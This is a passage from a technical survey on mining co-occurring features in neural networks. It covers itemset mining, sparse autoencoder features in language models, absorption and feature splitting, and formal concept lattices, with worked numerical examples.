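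For example, take 1,000 transactions and ten features, each active in 100 of them. With single features only, each codeword is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits long and the data take 3,322 bits. If A and B are always active together, one codeword for AB can replace two. That leaves nine codewords in use, each 3.17 bits long and used 100 times, so the data take 2,853 bits. The pattern AB saves 469 bits and takes only about 10 bits to write into the table.

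If A and B are active together in just 10 transactions, the number expected by chance, adding AB makes the description of the data 13 bits longer because the short codewords must be shared among more patterns, so the method rejects the pair. It also rejects pairs whose very high lift rests on little evidence, such as two features that are each active only once, in the same transaction. In a table with 1,000 active entries, adding their pattern would save about 11 bits but add about 30.

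This is a much better filter than support alone, but it still filters on the data, so it misses pairs that interact but co-occur no more often than expected by chance. The designer also has to decide how many bits to use to encode each kind of pattern, which, as Galbrun notes, can lead to accusations of "putting your fingers on the scale".

### How many itemsets an SAE produces

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* describes SAEs with 82,944 features, 64 of which are active on each token. The table below also uses 64 active features per token, but with a smaller dictionary of 16,384 features.

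| | In the dictionary | On one token | Average occurrences in a million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pairs | 134,209,536 | 2,016 | 15 |
| Triples | about $7.3 \times 10^{11}$ | 41,664 | 0.06 |

Counting pairs doesn't really need a mining algorithm, because a program with four-byte counters can keep a count for every pair in about 540 megabytes. Triples would need 2.9 terabytes, nearly all of it zeros, so Apriori's pruning and FP-growth's tree begin to matter. Triples also require more data. The average triple occurs 0.06 times in a million tokens, and would need about 18 million tokens to occur once.

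An itemset can't be more frequent than its rarest feature, which makes it hard to choose a minimum support. The average feature in this dictionary is active on 64/16,384, or 0.4%, of tokens, but many interesting features are far rarer. Suppose a feature for a particular medicine is active on one token in 100,000. It appears 10 times in a million tokens, so a miner will find pairs that include it only if the minimum support is 10 or lower. But with a minimum support of 10, about 93% of the 134 million possible pairs would pass by chance if all features were equally common and independent.

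Pattern explosion, where the number of frequent itemsets becomes very large, is worse when some features are almost always active. Ten independent features that are each active on 90% of tokens are all active together on about 35%, so all 1,023 of their non-empty combinations are frequent. If "star" and "coffee" form a frequent pair, the miner may list it once alone and again with each of the 1,023 combinations, since each version keeps about 35% or more of the pair's support. The number of rules grows even faster, because an itemset of 12 features can be split into an antecedent and a consequent in 4,094 ways.

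A faster miner wouldn't help much, because someone would still have to read the list of itemsets or test each one by running the model several times.

### Shortening the list

Sampling tokens is the simplest way to save time, but it does little to shorten the list of itemsets. Most itemsets above a percentage threshold in the whole corpus will also be above it in the sample, and a smaller sample adds more that pass by chance. An itemset with a support of 0.01% occurs about 100 times in a million randomly chosen tokens, give or take 10, and about 10 times in 100,000, give or take 3. The real error is larger than these figures suggest because tokens from the same document resemble one another.

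Targeted mining is more effective. *Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data* (Karabulut, Groth and Degeler, 2025) describes two common forms. Item constraints restrict the miner to itemsets that contain chosen items, and top-$k$ mining fixes the number of rules in advance. Considering only triples that contain one chosen feature leaves about 134 million triples, roughly the number of pairs in the full dictionary.

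An output event is probably the best item to choose for finding interactions. If the model predicts "Starbucks" on 1,000 of a million tokens, a miner can search those 1,000 for candidate pairs. A second pass over all the tokens then counts only the candidates and fills in the four cells of the interaction contrast. The drawback is that the search covers only one output at a time.

Karabulut and colleagues also propose their own miner, Aerial+, which replaces counting with a neural network. They train an autoencoder to reproduce the rows of a table, mark one or two items as present, and see which other items the autoencoder reconstructs with a probability above 0.8. They estimate that Aerial+ could handle tens of thousands of columns on a laptop in a day, but this is an extrapolation from experiments on tables with at most 155 items. For rules with two-item antecedents, it would also still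 have to check the same 134 million pairs.

The remaining remedy is to remove features that are active nearly everywhere, though there is no agreed cut-off. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) sets the threshold for a high-frequency feature at 10% of tokens. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* classes a neuron as always on if it is among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts.

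A filter of this kind discards real information. The first of these two studies looks for language-specific features only among those active on more than 10% of that language's tokens, so mining a French corpus with a 10% filter could remove the features that mark the text as French. Sun and colleagues sort dense features into several types with automated tests, which they built to show that these features have functions. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, some distinguish meaningful words from the rest, and others raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. A feature with a function can take part in an interaction. It seems wiser to leave dense features out of the mining but keep them in the model during interventions.

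### Rules mined from neural networks

*Mining Mid-level Visual Patterns with Deep CNN Activations* (2015) ran Apriori on image patches, building a transaction from each patch's 20 largest activations. Each transaction also had an item recording whether the patch came from an image of the target category, such as cars. The method kept itemsets with support above 0.01% if the rule from the itemset to the category had high confidence. On one benchmark, the minimum confidence was 60% or 80%, depending on the network.

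The researchers settled on transactions of 20 activations because the search space grows exponentially with transaction length. Increasing the length from 10 to 20 raised the final classifier's average precision from 85.4% to 87.3%, but increasing it to 30 added only another 0.3 points.

They also measured what is lost by converting activations to binary transactions. On a dataset of indoor scenes, a classifier using all the activations reached an accuracy of 65.2%. Keeping only the 20 largest values of each patch lowered this to 56.3%, but replacing those values with 1s raised it to 59.2%. In this scene-recognition test, then, the loss came from dropping the small activations, and binarising the large ones did no harm. However, a later study, *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (2024), notes that binarising may lose some of the differences it found. It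 mined 676 activations from the first layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, with a separate threshold for each neuron.

*Mining Mid-level Visual Patterns with Deep CNN Activations* evaluated its itemsets by classification accuracy and did not test the effect of switching off a mined group of activations. The category in its rules was the image's true label, not the network's prediction. The rules therefore describe what the activations indicate about an image, but do not show how the network uses them.

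*What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) introduces ExplaiNN, an algorithm that looks for rules between neurons in different layers of image classifiers, or between the output classes and neurons in the last hidden layer. It counts a neuron as active when its value is above zero, and selects rules by description length.

ExplaiNN's rules tolerate noise because a rule can apply when only some of the neurons in its antecedent are active. The algorithm chooses the required number to make the description as short as possible. If one active neuron is enough, the antecedent means "any of these", which suits output classes because only one class can be correct. The algorithm begins with single-neuron consequents and merges rules with similar antecedents until merging no longer shortens the description. One rule links seven small dog breeds to five neurons that together respond to these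 breeds' characteristic face.

ExplaiNN took minutes on the smaller datasets and up to six hours on ImageNet, and it returned between a few hundred and 3,000 rules. When Fischer and colleagues planted up to 500 known rules in artificial data, ExplaiNN recovered them with high precision and recall.

They tested the rules by intervention. For each class, they took the neurons that the rules linked to it and zeroed the weights from those neurons to the class's score. Accuracy fell much further than when they zeroed the same number of random weights, and in most cases it fell to 0%. The mined neurons clearly matter to their classes, but random weights are an easy baseline to beat. A fairer baseline would be the same number of weights with the largest average contribution to the class.

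This test can't reveal interactions, because a class's score is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. Removing two of the weights changes the score by exactly the sum of the changes from removing each one separately, so the interaction in the score is always zero. Fischer and colleagues describe their method as a way to explore how neurons interact, but by "interact" they mean that the neurons are active together.

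*ARM-Explainer* (Sharman and Hassini, 2025) applied FP-growth to a graph neural network, which processes points and the links between them. This network searches for the largest clique, a group of points that are all linked to one another, and gives each point a probability of belonging to it. Each transaction is a point. Its items are the point's properties, such as its number of links, sorted into five equal bands within each graph, and the band of its predicted probability. With a minimum support of 5% and a minimum confidence of 10%, the method produced 60 rules.

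The eight rules with the highest lift have a median lift of 2.42 and a median confidence of 0.49. For instance, in one set of large, dense graphs, points in the lowest fifth by number of links have a 49.9% chance of being in the top fifth by predicted probability. Since a fifth of all points are in the top fifth, the lift is 2.5. In graphs from Twitter, the network instead tended to give higher probabilities to points with many links.

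All eight rules have a single antecedent, so none combines properties that could interact. The items are also inputs and outputs, not internal activations. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (2024) mines activation patterns inside graph networks and describes the parts of the graphs where each pattern occurs. Sharman and Hassini did not test their rules by changing a property and rerunning the network. They retrained it with nine properties instead of two, which raised the median size of the largest clique found in the dense graphs from 29.5 to 36. This shows that the extra properties are useful, but it tests a new network, not the rules mined from the old one.

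### Near misses in language models

No published study seems to have run a standard itemset miner on a language model's SAE features and then tested the results by intervention. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) comes close, but it works with neurons and doesn't mine their activations for itemsets. It learns rules that predict when a model will succeed at a task such as arithmetic. Another language model proposes the rules' conditions, which describe the input, for example "first operand divisible by 3". The method then removes nested groups of neurons to find the ones whose effect depends on a rule.

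The study of neuron communities includes both co-occurrence mining and interventions, and is missing only an itemset miner and a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. For each prompt, they listed the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated influence on the model's most likely next token. These lists serve as transactions. Because they record influence instead of activity, co-occurrence in them should come closer to showing that neurons act together. The researchers linked two neurons if the pair appeared together in at least five lists and far more often than their separate frequencies would predict (a z-score of 8 or more). An algorithm then divided the network of linked neurons into groups.

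At any one setting, a neuron can belong to only one group. This avoids pattern explosion but separates a neuron that works in several combinations from some of its partners. An itemset miner would allow groups to overlap. Running the algorithm at six settings and pooling the groups partly made up for this, raising the share of new prompts with a successful group from at most 5.7% with a single setting to 10.3%, compared with 3% for a random baseline. A group counted as successful if removing it substantially changed the model's prediction, but keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in at least one layer did not.

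The researchers tried all 64 combinations of keeping or removing six neurons that together make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when the next-token probabilities are unchanged. With the other neurons in the same layers mostly removed, the divergence was 0.06 with all six in place, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one missing, and 4.56 with none. Part of this jump arises because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If six equal changes each added 0.01 on their own and their effects on the logits summed, together they would add about 0.36. The observed increase is more than ten times as large, which suggests that the neurons are redundant. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

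## Surveys of features that fire together in language models

Surveys of SAE features mostly count how often pairs of features are active together, then group the features whose pairs score highly. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom did an early survey in 2024 on SAEs for two small models, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma-2-2B. According to *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026), the survey linked features in the same layer by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of transactions in which both features are active divided by the number in which at least one is. It then grouped strongly linked features into clusters.

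Clarke and co-workers distinguished two reasons for such clusters, composition and ambiguity. In compositional clusters, the features describe different aspects of the same token. One such cluster has a feature for each day of the week and another feature that is active when the token begins with a space, as in " Monday". When a day feature and the space feature are active together, each is roughly half as strong as the day feature is alone. In ambiguous clusters, the features represent competing readings of the text. Compositional clusters tended to have one central feature linked to all the others, while in ambiguous ones nearly every feature was linked to every other. Exceptions include a cluster that encodes a token's position in a web address, which looks compositional but has no central feature.

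Neither composition nor ambiguity implies an interaction, because the day feature and the space feature could each add a fixed amount to every logit. The halved activations are a more interesting clue, but they are lost in a binary table.

The survey found more co-occurrence in small SAEs than in large ones, partly because a smaller dictionary has fewer possible pairs of features. With 64 active features per token, the average pair occurs 15 times in a million tokens in a dictionary of 16,384 features, but about once in a dictionary of 65,536. The Jaccard similarity expected by chance for two average features also falls to a quarter. Comparing SAEs of different widths therefore requires a measure that corrects for chance.

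### Seven scores for one pair

The choice of measure matters within a single SAE too. The table lists seven measures for the earlier example, where star is active in 100 of 1,000 transactions, coffee in 50, and both in 20. The last column gives the values the measures would take if the features were independent and had the same frequencies.

| Measure | Definition | Star and coffee | If independent |
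|---|---|---:|---:|
| Simple matching | share of transactions with both or neither | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Overlap | joint count ÷ count of the rarer feature | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Dice | 2 × joint count ÷ sum of the two counts | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Jaccard | joint count ÷ count of either | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Phi | correlation of the two columns | 0.23 | 0 |
| Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) | log lift ÷ −log support | 0.35 | 0 |
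| Normalised mutual information | mutual information ÷ √(product of the entropies) | 0.07 | 0 |

The association barely changes the simple matching score, because sparse features are inactive together most of the time. Mutual information measures how much the state of one feature reveals about the state of the other, so it is also positive for features that fire together less often than chance would predict. Two features that are each active half of the time, and never together, get the highest possible score of 1.

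All seven measures come from the same four counts, so changing the measure only changes which pairs head the list.

### Clusters that follow the corpus

Li and colleagues grouped the features of their Gemma-2-2B SAE by how often they fired in the same 256-token block, using 50,000 documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, papers and other text. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split roughly into short messages and dialogue, and scientific papers. The groups correspond to genres of text, and Li and colleagues call them functional only in the sense that their features tend to fire in the same documents.

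They also asked whether features in the same group have similar decoder directions. A classifier predicted a feature's group from its direction far better than from a random direction, by 74 standard deviations when phi defined the groups. Co-occurrence and geometry are therefore certainly related, but this figure measures how sure we can be of the relation, not how strong it is.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use co-occurrence to study text. They pass documents through Llama 3.3 70B, record which of an SAE's 65,536 features are active anywhere in each document, and rank the pairs by NPMI. To skip obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", they drop those with similar labels. As a test, they hide ten documents with planted correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 documents from the Pile. The ranking recovers the planted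 pairs, while a language model asked to find correlations does so unreliably.

In a sample of the Pile, question-and-answer features co-occurred with software features, and biography features co-occurred with features for lists of categories. The first pair came from StackExchange-style discussions (StackExchange is a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers), and the second from Wikipedia articles with their category labels. Jiang and colleagues point out that one model can read text written by any other. Pairs found this way are properties of the documents, detected through the features of the model that reads them.

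A textbook makes it easier to check clusters against a known structure. Winnicki and colleagues used a biology textbook and an SAE with about 65,000 features. They counted a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation passed a threshold set for that feature. They counted it as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it was present in any sentence of that unit. They built a Jaccard graph at each scale. Two features that occur in different sentences of the same chapter, and nowhere else, have a similarity of 0 at the sentence scale and 1 at the chapter scale.

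Features from the same chapter ended up close together in these graphs, partly because of how Winnicki and colleagues selected the features. Before making the graphs, they removed features that were not specific to biology, using textbooks on world history and geology for comparison, and their filter took into account whether a feature was concentrated in particular chapters. To study mechanisms, they used a separate graph instead of the co-occurrence graph. They built it from a transcoder, a sparse network that here maps one layer's activations to the next layer's.

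The largest set of clusters comes from an audit of training data, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B (at layer 24 according to the main text, but layer 20 in the appendix). They computed normalised mutual information for every pair of features on the SAE's training text and linked the top 1% of pairs. They then applied the Leiden algorithm, which finds groups with many internal links and few external ones, and obtained 814 clusters of at least four features.

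The top 1% of 2.1 billion pairs is about 21 million links, or some 650 per feature on average. A percentage cut-off always yields the same number of links, however strongly or weakly the features are associated. Still, the researchers were able to use the clusters to predict what a model would learn from about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The predictions explained 90% of the variance in how the clusters' activity changed after training. This is good evidence that the clusters track properties of text that training can amplify. The test did not examine the joint effect of any two features.

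### How an SAE creates and hides co-occurrence

The audit used clusters because large SAEs often divide one concept among several features, which is called feature splitting. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives the example of a "San Francisco" feature that is a single feature in an SAE with one million features, two in an SAE with four million, and eleven in one with 34 million. If the single feature had occurred with a "fog" feature 110 times, and the eleven features divided those occurrences evenly, each new pair would occur 10 times. A minimum support of 50 would keep the original pair and discard all eleven new ones.

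Feature splitting can also create co-occurrence. According to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), wider SAEs keep a similar number of coarse features and add a longer tail of finer ones, so a coarse and a fine feature for the same concept can both be active on one token. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* found five features for coffee in a single SAE, and their written descriptions did little to distinguish them. If all five are active on the word "espresso", a miner will find a frequent itemset with very high lift that reflects only the single concept of coffee.

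When a general feature and a specific one overlap, an SAE may stop them from firing together. This is called absorption, and toy models show how it arises. Researchers build artificial activations by adding up known directions, then train an SAE on them and compare its features with the true ones. Suppose the true features include "animal" and "dog", with perpendicular directions of length one, and "dog" only ever occurs with "animal". To represent a dog with separate features, the SAE needs two activations of 1, for a total sparsity penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along the sum needs one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41.

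In such an experiment with four true features and four SAE features, the SAE took the cheaper option. Its feature for the specific concept pointed along the sum of both directions, and its feature for the general concept was active only when the specific one was absent. In a corpus of 1,000 tokens with 100 animals, 40 of them dogs, the counts would change like this:

| | True features | SAE features after absorption |
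|---|---:|---:|
| Animal active | 100 | 60 |
| Dog active | 40 | 40 |
| Both active | 40 | 0 |
| Lift | 10 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.61 | −0.05 |

The rule "dog, therefore animal" has a confidence of 1 for the true features and 0 for the SAE features. A concept lattice built from the SAE features would likewise fail to place dogs among the animals. Absorption also complicates interventions, because activating both SAE features to measure their interaction adds the animal direction to the activation twice, which never happens on real text.

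This can happen even when the SAE has spare capacity. In another toy model, four true features occurred independently and the SAE had room for eight. It learned an extra feature for one pair of true features occurring together, and the separate features for that pair stayed off whenever the extra one was active. Requiring the encoder and decoder to use the same directions solved the problem in both cases.

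An SAE with too few features can produce misleading co-occurrences. In a toy model with 20 true features and an SAE with five, researchers made one unrepresented feature occur whenever either of two represented features did. Each of the two corresponding SAE features absorbed part of the unrepresented feature and a negative part of the other, so both became weakly active when the unrepresented feature occurred alone. With an activation threshold of zero, the two would be counted as co-occurring on tokens where neither of their main concepts is present.

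This is merging, and no SAE can undo it when two true features always occur together in the same proportion, because only their sum appears in the data. More generally, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that a set of activations can have more than one factorisation into sparse features, and that the features of Top-K SAEs depend heavily on the random seed used in training. This dependence matters for judging whether a mined pattern is a false discovery.

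Top-K SAEs allow only $K$ active features per token, which also lowers co-occurrence, though only slightly on average. If an SAE chose its $K$ features at random from a large dictionary, any two features would have a lift of about $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.98 for $K = 64$ and 0.8 for $K = 5$. In practice, the limit mainly affects features with small activations, which are the first to drop out when a token has a lot of content. Apparent avoidance between two such features means little unless the null model accounts for this limit. BatchTopK SAEs, which *Anatomy of Post-Training* used, apply the limit across a whole batch, so a token with more content can have more active features.

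### Adding an adjective

Adding an adjective to a noun, as in changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel", can remove some of the features active on the noun as well as add features for the adjective. Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 nouns, placing each in the sentence "This is a …" with up to five adjectives and comparing the features active on the noun itself. Between 20% and 60% of the noun's original features typically disappeared, and the share rose with the number of adjectives.

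A Top-K SAE limits how many features can be active at once, which makes some loss unavoidable, but the losses were similar for SAEs without a fixed limit. Absorption doesn't fully explain the losses either, since Matryoshka SAEs, which use a training method designed to reduce it, showed much the same pattern. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model Bolik and colleagues studied, about 80% of the lost features that had been active in earlier layers were close to the threshold for becoming active on the noun, and only a few were well below it. Evidently, a small change in the activation can greatly change the set of active features.

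The losses compound for itemsets. If each of a noun's features has an independent 60% chance of still firing when an adjective modifies the noun, a set of three still fires together only 22% of the time. A mining algorithm would then underestimate the support of the noun's features, and the number of closed itemsets would grow.

The SAE's own nonlinearity could explain the missing features, so they are not evidence that the model combines "yellow" and "shovel" nonlinearly. Suppose the adjective adds a fixed vector to the noun's activation. If that vector points slightly away from a feature's encoder direction, it can push the feature below its threshold.

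### Phi as a test of the dictionary

Some researchers use co-occurrence to judge the SAE itself. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) wants features to be atomic, with each standing for a single concept, and measures this by the average absolute value of phi over all pairs. The method trains a second, smaller SAE to rebuild the main SAE's decoder directions from a few shared parts. Training penalizes the main SAE for every direction that is easy to rebuild, which pushes its features to be more independent.

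On GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 features and 35 million tokens of web text, the penalty reduced the average by 7.5%, from 0.00227 to about 0.0021. However, four other SAEs trained without the penalty averaged about 0.00215, and the reduction relative to them is only about 2%. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the changes in phi were small and mixed.

It is also unclear what such a small average measures. The SAE has 64 active features per token, so an average feature is active on 0.31% of tokens. Two features this rare that never fire together have a phi of −0.0031, which is larger in absolute value than the reported average. Much of the average may therefore come from features that fire together less often than chance. A perfect dictionary would not have a phi of zero either, because real concepts occur together. Levinson makes a similar point about the strongest penalty, which raised the average slightly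 and made the reconstruction much worse.

Individual examples are more persuasive, but they also have problems. The ordinary SAE had one feature for the word "too", while the penalised SAE had one for "too hot" and another for "me too". Their phi coefficients with the original feature were 0.71 and 0.80. Correlations this high are possible only if the two new features have a phi of at least 0.14 with each other, which is more than 60 times the average. The new features must therefore often fire on the same tokens, even though the two senses of "too" rarely coincide.

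The method has some independent support. A language model used each feature's description to tell real examples from altered ones, and scored 7.6% higher on the penalised SAE. This suggests that the features became easier to describe, which is useful regardless of how phi changed.

### One concept spread over many features

Some concepts don't fit a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that Llama-3.1-8B represents days of the week, colours, years and temperatures along curves or curved surfaces. An SAE can cover such a shape with a few features that are each active across all of it, or with many that are each active on one part. The SAEs they trained mostly did something in between.

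For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit and others for the decade. The year 1987 might then activate a "7" feature and a "1980s" feature. Co-occurrence mining would report these as a pair, though together they only give a position on one curve. Features for different last digits would hardly ever fire together, so no frequent itemset would show that they belong to the same concept.

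To find such groups, the researchers fitted an Ising model, the pairwise maximum-entropy model with states of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Its couplings are positive for features that fire together and negative for those that exclude each other, after accounting for the other features in the model. In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, these couplings and the conditional probability of joint activation separated the three concepts most clearly. The similarity of decoder directions and the correlation between activation sizes failed to separate them. For these features at least, data on whether features fired worked better than data on how strongly they fired.

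The failure of decoder directions is compatible with the link that Li and colleagues found between co-occurrence and geometry. They were sorting thousands of features into a few genres, whereas features that cover neighbouring parts of a curve don't have to point in the same direction.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues describe the couplings as direct interactions that reflect functional relationships between features. In this report's terms, they are associations. The model removes an association between two features when other features in the model can account for it, but the coupling between "coffee" and "cup" remains if they are directly associated in the text.

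### From clusters to effects

A few surveys link features in different layers, which seems closer to tracing a computation. Winnicki and colleagues summarise work by Balcells and co-workers, who found features that pass from one layer to the next and combinations that resemble logical operations. Both patterns have simpler explanations. Each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest in place, so an SAE at the next layer will often find nearly the same feature. An apparent logical AND can come from the SAE's encoder. If the encoder adds the contributions of two features and has a threshold that only their sum exceeds, the new feature is active exactly when both are, even if the model did nothing nonlinear between the layers.

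In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) surveyed features that fire together and then ran interventions. For prompts such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by a few worked examples, they took the five most active features on each token in every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They linked features in adjacent layers whose activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, and removed features active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus. The remaining links divided the features into separate components.

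Some components were consistent across prompts. For example, prompts about China's capital and China's currency produced the same main component for China. Co-occurrence had reduced thousands of features to a short list of these groups, all of which passed the same test of correlation. But when the researchers removed each component in turn, typically only two or three had a markedly larger effect on the model's output than the rest.

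Removing a whole component measures only the total effect of its features, which leaves open whether they interact.

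## Concept lattices built from features and tokens

Several of these surveys put each feature in a single cluster, so a "French" feature that is active on both Paris and baguettes has to go with either the cities or the food. Formal concept analysis (FCA), which Rudolf Wille introduced in 1982, does not have this restriction. It starts from a table of inputs and features, finds every group of inputs that can be defined by the features they share, and orders the groups by inclusion, so one group can lie inside several larger ones.

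### Six concepts from four inputs

| | City | French | Capital |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Paris | × | × | × |
| Lyon | × | × | |
| Rome | × | | × |
| Baguette | | × | |

FCA uses two maps, one from inputs to features and one back. For a set of inputs $A$ and a set of features $B$, Carr, Leisegang and colleagues (2025), in *Rational Inference in Formal Concept Analysis*, write them as

$$A^{\uparrow} = \{\text{features that every input in } A \text{ has}\}, \qquad B^{\downarrow} = \{\text{inputs that have every feature in } B\}.$$

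The second map takes {capital} to {Paris, Rome}, and the first takes that set to {city, capital}. The round trip adds "city" because both capitals in the table are cities, so {capital} is not closed. Its closure is {city, capital}, which is closed because another round trip adds nothing.

A formal concept is a set of inputs paired with a set of features, where each of the two maps turns one set into the other. *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) describes it as a rectangle that, after some reordering of rows and columns, is full of crosses and cannot be extended by another row or column. The table has six formal concepts.

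| Inputs | Features |
|---|---|
| Paris, Lyon, Rome, baguette | none |
| Paris, Lyon, Rome | city |
| Paris, Lyon, baguette | French |
| Paris, Lyon | city, French |
| Paris, Rome | city, capital |
| Paris | city, French, capital |

A simple way to find them is to add one feature at a time and intersect its inputs with every set found so far. We start with all four inputs. City adds {Paris, Lyon, Rome}. French adds {Paris, Lyon, baguette} and its intersection with the City set, {Paris, Lyon}. Capital adds {Paris, Rome} and its intersection with the French set, {Paris}. The first map then gives the features for each set. Ganter's NextClosure algorithm instead generates the closed sets in a fixed order, so it doesn't need to store earlier ones.

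One concept is below another if its inputs are a subset of the other's, which also means its features are a superset. "City, French" is below both "city" and "French". Any two concepts have a largest concept below both, called their meet, and a smallest concept above both, called their join, so the ordered set is a lattice. We get the meet by intersecting the inputs and the join by intersecting the features. For "city, French" and "city, capital", the meet is Paris and the join is "city".

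An implication $B \rightarrow C$ holds if every input with the features $B$ also has the features $C$, or equivalently if $B^{\downarrow} \subseteq C^{\downarrow}$. Here {Paris, Rome} is a subset of {Paris, Lyon, Rome}, so capital → city holds. The reverse fails because Lyon is a city but not a capital. In mining terms, an implication is an association rule with a confidence of 1.

The feature sets of the six concepts are the closed itemsets of the table. Three features have eight subsets, and the two that are not closed, {capital} and {French, capital}, are the only ones that contain capital without city. So the single implication capital → city determines all six feature sets. Once a miner has listed the closed itemsets, comparing them by inclusion gives the order of the concepts in FCA.

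### How large a lattice gets

The number of concepts can grow exponentially, as the number of closed itemsets did for the copyright notice with 20 imperfect copies. Schmitt gives an upper limit of $2^{\min(n,d)}$ for $n$ inputs and $d$ features.

Sparsity puts only a loose limit on the number of concepts. A concept's features are all active on each of its tokens, so $n$ tokens with $k$ active features each have at most $n \times 2^k$ concepts, plus one with no tokens. With 64 active features per token, this limit is too high to be useful. *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis* (Endres and Földiák, 2008) illustrates the effect of sparsity with random codes for ten stimuli and ten neurons. One active neuron per stimulus gave 12 concepts, one for each stimulus plus the top and bottom of the lattice, while five gave a much larger and deeper lattice.

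The usual remedy is to keep only concepts with a minimum support. A concept always has at least as many inputs as the ones below it, so this removes the lower part of the lattice and leaves the top in one piece. Researchers therefore call the result an iceberg lattice. As in itemset mining, raising the minimum removes the rarest combinations first. In the example, a minimum support of two inputs removes only the concept for Paris.

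Schmitt reduces the computation by finding only the closures of single inputs and single features. This gives at most $n + d$ concepts, or about 1.02 million for a million tokens and 16,384 features. In the example, it finds five of the six concepts. But a search for interactions needs pairs of features, and this method skips most of them. It finds a pair's concept only when that is also the concept of a single feature or a single token.

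### When an implication has exceptions

A single counterexample breaks an implication. If the city feature's activation fell just below its threshold on one token of "Rome", capital → city would fail. Carr and colleagues propose a version for rules that normally hold. The user ranks the inputs by how typical they are, and "birds fly" holds if the most typical birds all fly, even though penguins don't. For SAE features, someone would have to rank millions of tokens this way.

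It is easier to accept any rule with high enough confidence. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) use confidence as one test of a hierarchy, measuring how often a general feature is active when a more specific one is. They found that absorption systematically damages the hierarchy in SAEs for images. They also describe a soft form of absorption, where the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. A lattice built from a yes/no table would miss this weakening completely.

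Relaxing the implication also makes it non-transitive. If 70% of A's inputs are in B and 70% of B's are in C, A and C may still have no inputs in common. The relaxed relation is therefore not an order, and the theorems about lattices no longer apply to it.

If the implication capital → city holds exactly, no input has capital without city, so one of the four cells of the interaction contrast is empty. Measuring the interaction then requires an intervention or new text, as it does for features that never fire together.

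### Why several features can fit better than one

Each feature in the table corresponds to a word that a person chose, but SAE features rarely match such words neatly. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* gives conditions under which a combination of features can pick out a human category when no single feature can. It defines a unit as the set of inputs on which several chosen features are all active.

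A feature in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. Suppose three inputs have activations 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A feature that is active above 2.5 picks out 3. No single feature can pick out 2, which has a neighbour on each side, but two features can do it together if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5. No set of features can pick out 1 and 3 without 2, because any feature that is active on both 1 and 3 is also active on 2.

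In more dimensions, let $C$ be the inputs in the category and $D$ the others, and let $\mathrm{Conv}$ stand for the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains a set of points. For a finite set of inputs, the conditions are

$$\text{one feature: } \mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \mathrm{Conv}(D) = \varnothing, \qquad \text{several features: } \mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap D = \varnothing .$$

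The second condition is weaker because each feature has to exclude only some of the other inputs. If it holds, every input in $D$ lies outside the hull of $C$, and for each one we can put a boundary between that input and the hull. If it fails, some input in $D$ lies inside the hull, and any unit that contains $C$ must also contain that input.

Combinations of features also let a dictionary represent more categories. A million categories would need a million features if each had its own, but only 1,414 if each is assigned a unique subset of one or two features. These claims describe what an encoder could represent, and don't guarantee that the regions are useful or that training finds them.

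The results on trained SAEs are more modest but in the same direction. The experiments score a unit by F1, which combines precision (the share of the unit that belongs to the category) and recall (the share of the category that the unit contains) and equals 1 for a perfect match. On artificial data with one cluster surrounded by others, F1 rose from 0.405 for one ReLU feature to 0.887 for seven. On photographs of tench, a kind of fish, five features raised it from 0.446 to 0.768. On sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, three features raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590.

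For 13 of the 15 image classes and review ratings, the best score with a ReLU SAE came from several features. But for 12 of the 15, the best score across both types of SAE came from a single Top-K feature. In a Top-K SAE, competition between features helps shape the region where each one is active.

In all of these tests, the researchers took the intersection themselves after running the model and the SAE, so the model itself might not compute it anywhere.

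### First letters in Gemma

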